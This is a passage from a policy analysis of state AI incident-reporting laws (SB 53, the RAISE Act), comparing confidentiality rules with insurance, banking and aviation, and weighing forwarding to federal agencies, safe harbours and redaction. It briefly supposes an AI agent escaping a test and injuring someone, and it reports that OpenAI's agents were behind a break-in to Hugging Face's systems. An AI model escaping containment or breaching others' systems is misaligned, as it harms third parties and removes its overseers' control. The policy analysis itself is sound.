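| Condition | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | NAIC model law | New York insurance law | Federal banking laws |
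|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipient must keep the material confidential | No | No | Yes, by written agreement | Yes, by agreement, with its legal authority verified in writing | Yes, by statute |
| Submitting or sharing material does not waive privilege | No such rule | No such rule | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agency that supplied the material gets notice before the recipient discloses it | No | No | No | No | Yes |
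| Company gets notice before one agency shares with another | No | No | No | No | No |
| Recipient may not use the material to penalise the company | No | No | No | No | No |

As the last two rows show, insurance and banking regulators can also share a company's information without warning it, and the recipients can use that information in enforcement. The AI laws differ mainly in omitting the duty of confidentiality and the protection for privilege.

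Legislators may have omitted the duty of confidentiality to let officials act quickly. An official who learns that a stolen model is attacking hospitals should not have to wait for a federal lawyer to sign a confidentiality agreement. The New York State Senate's *Cybersecurity incident reviews* likewise lets the state share reports of cyberattacks on local governments with federal law enforcement and homeland security agencies to respond to threats, without requiring such an agreement. New York's legislators put the AI office in a department that was already subject to the stricter insurance rule, but did not apply that rule to AI.

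The emergency explanation has weaknesses, however. Because developers must report the most urgent incidents directly to an appropriate authority, many of the reports states forward will be less urgent. States could also sign agreements in advance, as the model insurance law allows. New York's law on local governments is an imperfect comparison because a city's report is less likely to contain trade secrets. The need for speed also does not explain the missing protection for privilege, since adding it would not delay officials.

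The first reading should prevail as a matter of law, because courts do not usually add conditions that a legislature left out. The omission still looks like a policy gap, because a standing agreement with the FBI and CISA would give developers more protection without slowing an emergency response. The states can sign such agreements without new legislation, but only legislation could reliably protect privilege.

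### Why a developer might report less

A developer controls most of what the state learns from an incident report. It is the first to judge whether an event meets the legal definition, and it decides how much to write beyond the four required items. If it expects an investigator to see the report, its lawyers have a reason to interpret the definition narrowly and keep the description short.

If an AI agent escapes from a test and someone is hurt, the most useful fact in the report might be that engineers had noticed the weakness that allowed the escape two months earlier and postponed fixing it. Other developers could learn from that and check their own systems. But a prosecutor could use it to show that the company knew about the danger, and the injured person's lawyer could use it to argue that the harm was foreseeable.

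Confidentiality only partly solves this problem. A federal agency could use facts from a report in a public complaint against the developer, and private plaintiffs could read that complaint. Plaintiffs might also demand the developer's own copy of the report. The NAIC says even the strong protections in its model law cover only the regulator's copy, so litigants can still seek the same information from the insurer.

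A cautious developer could comply with the law and still reveal very little. It could have lawyers direct the investigation in the hope that privilege would cover the findings, then file a few short answers on the last permitted day. A federal agency trying to prevent another incident would learn almost nothing from such a report.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025), a review of reporting systems in nine industries, describes carmakers that gave US safety regulators misleading and confusing answers about possible defects. One carmaker denied that a problem was related to safety and later recalled vehicles because of it. The review also cites research that found firms may keep fewer records if they fear that litigants will use them.

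The AI industry makes a version of the objection. The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) argues that information sharing quickly loses value if participants fear regulatory penalties, competitive harm or legal liability. The forum's members include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, which have an interest in limiting their liability. The forum is also describing voluntary exchanges, which it distinguishes from legally required reports.

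### What aviation and other industries show

The best-known attempt to protect candour is the Aviation Safety Reporting System. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others use it to report hazards and mistakes to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), generally cannot use the reports in enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975, according to Wei and Heim.

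Pilots also have a personal reason to file. If the FAA finds that a pilot broke a rule, the pilot can usually avoid a fine or suspension by showing that they reported the event to NASA within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent and the pilot's first in five years.

The volume of reports suggests this design works but does not show how much each part contributes. Separating the collector from the regulator, removing names and waiving penalties could each encourage reporting. Wei and Heim cite no study that measured reporting before and after a regulator introduced immunity or limited its use of reports.

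The railways copied the aviation system with much less success. NASA also runs the Confidential Close Call Reporting System for the Federal Railroad Administration, but only 23 of about 800 American railway companies had joined by 2022. Some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Confidentiality and a trusted collector were evidently not enough to persuade most railways to join.

The most direct figure on legal protection comes from a survey of healthcare providers, in which 72% of the physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if the law protected the reports from discovery in court (Wei and Heim). This supports the objection, but the physicians were predicting their own individual behaviour, and a company with a legal department and a duty to report might respond differently.

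Aviation's reporting system is also a weak argument against sending serious AI incidents to investigators, because its confidentiality is designed for mistakes and close calls and does not cover accidents or crimes. Under FAA policy, NASA refers reports of crimes to the Justice Department and reports of accidents to federal accident investigators, with the names left in. Most critical safety incidents involve death, injury or very large losses, so they resemble the events that NASA forwards. Removing names would also protect the few frontier developers less than it protects pilots, who are hard to identify among many thousands.

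### How far this applies to a mandatory system

In a voluntary system, people who fear punishment can stay silent, so legal protection may determine whether they report at all. California requires developers to report critical safety incidents, so protection there would mainly affect how much detail they provide and how soon.

A legal duty to report can produce many reports even when the recipient is a regulator. Wei and Heim cite an analysis estimating that 90% of the reports in a central Food and Drug Administration database came from medical device manufacturers that were legally required to submit them. That figure does not show how candid the reports were or how many incidents the manufacturers left out.

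Research on data breaches gives more direct evidence on reporting to an enforcer. A 2023 study by Kesari found that requiring companies to report breaches to state attorneys general reduced consumer complaints of identity theft by an average of 10.1%. The duty may have worked by deterring unsafe practices, in which case the prospect of enforcement contributed to the benefit. But the study measured harm to consumers, so the reports could still have become less candid.

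Kesari also found that companies used gaps in the rules. Some states did not require companies to report breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report them even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. Complaints fell by 13.1% in states that closed this loophole. Developers could use SB 53's narrow definition of an incident in the same way, whether or not the state forwards reports.

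California's $1 million cap on penalties may be too low to prevent concealment, since it equals only 0.2% of the annual revenue above which a company counts as a large developer. A company facing much larger damages might decide that silence is worth the risk. But others may expose the incident. Hugging Face disclosed the July break-in to its systems on July 16, five days before OpenAI revealed that its agents were responsible (Arnold and Llerena, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, 2026).

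Forwarding also adds less legal risk than the objection suggests. Cal OES can already send an incident report to California's Attorney General, who has sued OpenAI. The additional risk comes mainly from federal criminal investigations and regulators such as the FTC. Sending a technical warning to CISA, which has little power to punish AI developers, should affect candour much less than sending a report to prosecutors or the FTC.

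The objection is strongest for events that developers have no duty to report, including most of the publicised AI incidents of 2026. Such events may be the most common. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents caused no harm and fewer than 1% caused major harm. Wei and Heim also find a consensus among researchers that organisations should not punish people for reporting their own near-misses.

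### The case for safe harbours

A safe harbour protects a company from some penalties if it meets certain conditions, such as reporting promptly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned, cited aviation's limited immunity as a way to encourage reporting. SB 53, passed later that year, makes reports confidential but gives developers no immunity for what they report.

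The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, returned to the idea after the Hugging Face incident. In GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, published in September 2026, Zaheed Kara recommends trialling safe harbours for candid, early reports. A trial makes sense because nobody yet knows whether AI developers would respond as aircraft pilots do. The White House's reported advice to limit regulatory liability for voluntary disclosures could provide some evidence, if federal agencies track what companies report and when.

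Besides leniency, Kara recommends mandatory reporting of near-misses, independent investigations of serious events, and rules on what data developers must preserve. With these measures, a company would gain less from filing a report with little detail, because an investigator could compare it with the evidence.

The Frontier Model Forum disagrees about near-misses, arguing that voluntary channels generally suit them better and that broad mandatory rules could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. It also warns that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if they are set on the assumption that a company has already found the cause.

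The evidence on candour partly supports the forum, but voluntary channels have a weakness. GovAI notes that the public learned of the recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, their victims and government testers. If California makes near-misses reportable, it could partly address the forum's concern by limiting how officials use those reports, while keeping fuller powers for incidents that hurt people.

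### The cost of not forwarding

Arnold and Llerena argue that if information stays in a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting without getting most of the benefit. Once a developer has investigated an incident and written the report, sending a copy to an agency that can respond takes little effort by comparison.

This argument is strongest when others are still in danger. If thieves have copied a model's weights through a flaw in widely used software, other developers' systems may have the same flaw. Withholding the report from CISA to encourage candour in future reports could leave those developers open to the same theft.

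Arnold and Llerena apply the same reasoning to internal-use risk summaries, which they consider among the most likely sources of information relevant to national security, and they criticise state laws that restrict sharing them. But insurance regulators give extra protection to the closest equivalent in their field because it is commercially sensitive. Developers may therefore most want to keep within the state the same summaries that would be most useful to federal agencies. Requiring stronger promises from the recipient would address both concerns better than prohibiting the transfer.

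### Redaction, use limits and notice

A state office can send different agencies different parts of a report. CISA needs to know how an attacker got in and which systems have the same weakness, but rarely which engineer postponed a repair. Cal OES could send CISA a technical summary immediately and withhold the company's account of its own mistakes until an agency explained why it needed that account. The FBI would more often need the full report, because who knew what may be central to a criminal case.

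Redaction works poorly if it removes information that the recipient would not know to ask for. The summary should therefore describe, in general terms, the additional material that Cal OES holds. Redacting the state's outgoing copy is also better than encouraging developers to file less detailed reports, because the state can later release only what developers have given it.

Another option is to limit what the recipient may do with a report. Under the Frontier Model Forum's 2025 information-sharing agreement, members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as improving safeguards or preparing for incidents. A state could ask CISA for a similar promise, on top of the limits already in some federal cyber statutes. The forum's agreement is between companies, so it is not evidence that a prosecutor would accept such terms.

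A reasonable limit would stop an agency from using the developer's own report as evidence in a civil penalty case. The agency could still investigate the same events independently, for example by interviewing witnesses and demanding the company's logs. Like aviation's protections, the limit should not cover crimes or protect a developer that conceals or misstates important facts. A promise to observe this limit would matter most from the FTC or a sector regulator, but those agencies have the least reason to make it.

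Notifying the developer would be simpler. In New York, the superintendent must already give notice and an opportunity to be heard before publishing some insurance filings, according to the New York State Senate's *Confidentiality of reports and filings*. That rule concerns publication, so a state office could use a shorter procedure for confidential forwarding. If a report is not urgent, the office might give the developer two days to mark trade secrets and correct mistakes before sending it.

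The developer could also use those two days to contact the federal agency directly and seek credit for reporting voluntarily. But it might go to court to block the transfer, so the office should make clear that the developer can comment on the transfer but not veto it. In an emergency, the office could send the report first and notify the developer afterwards. If officials suspect the developer of a crime, they should delay the notice until the FBI has secured the evidence.
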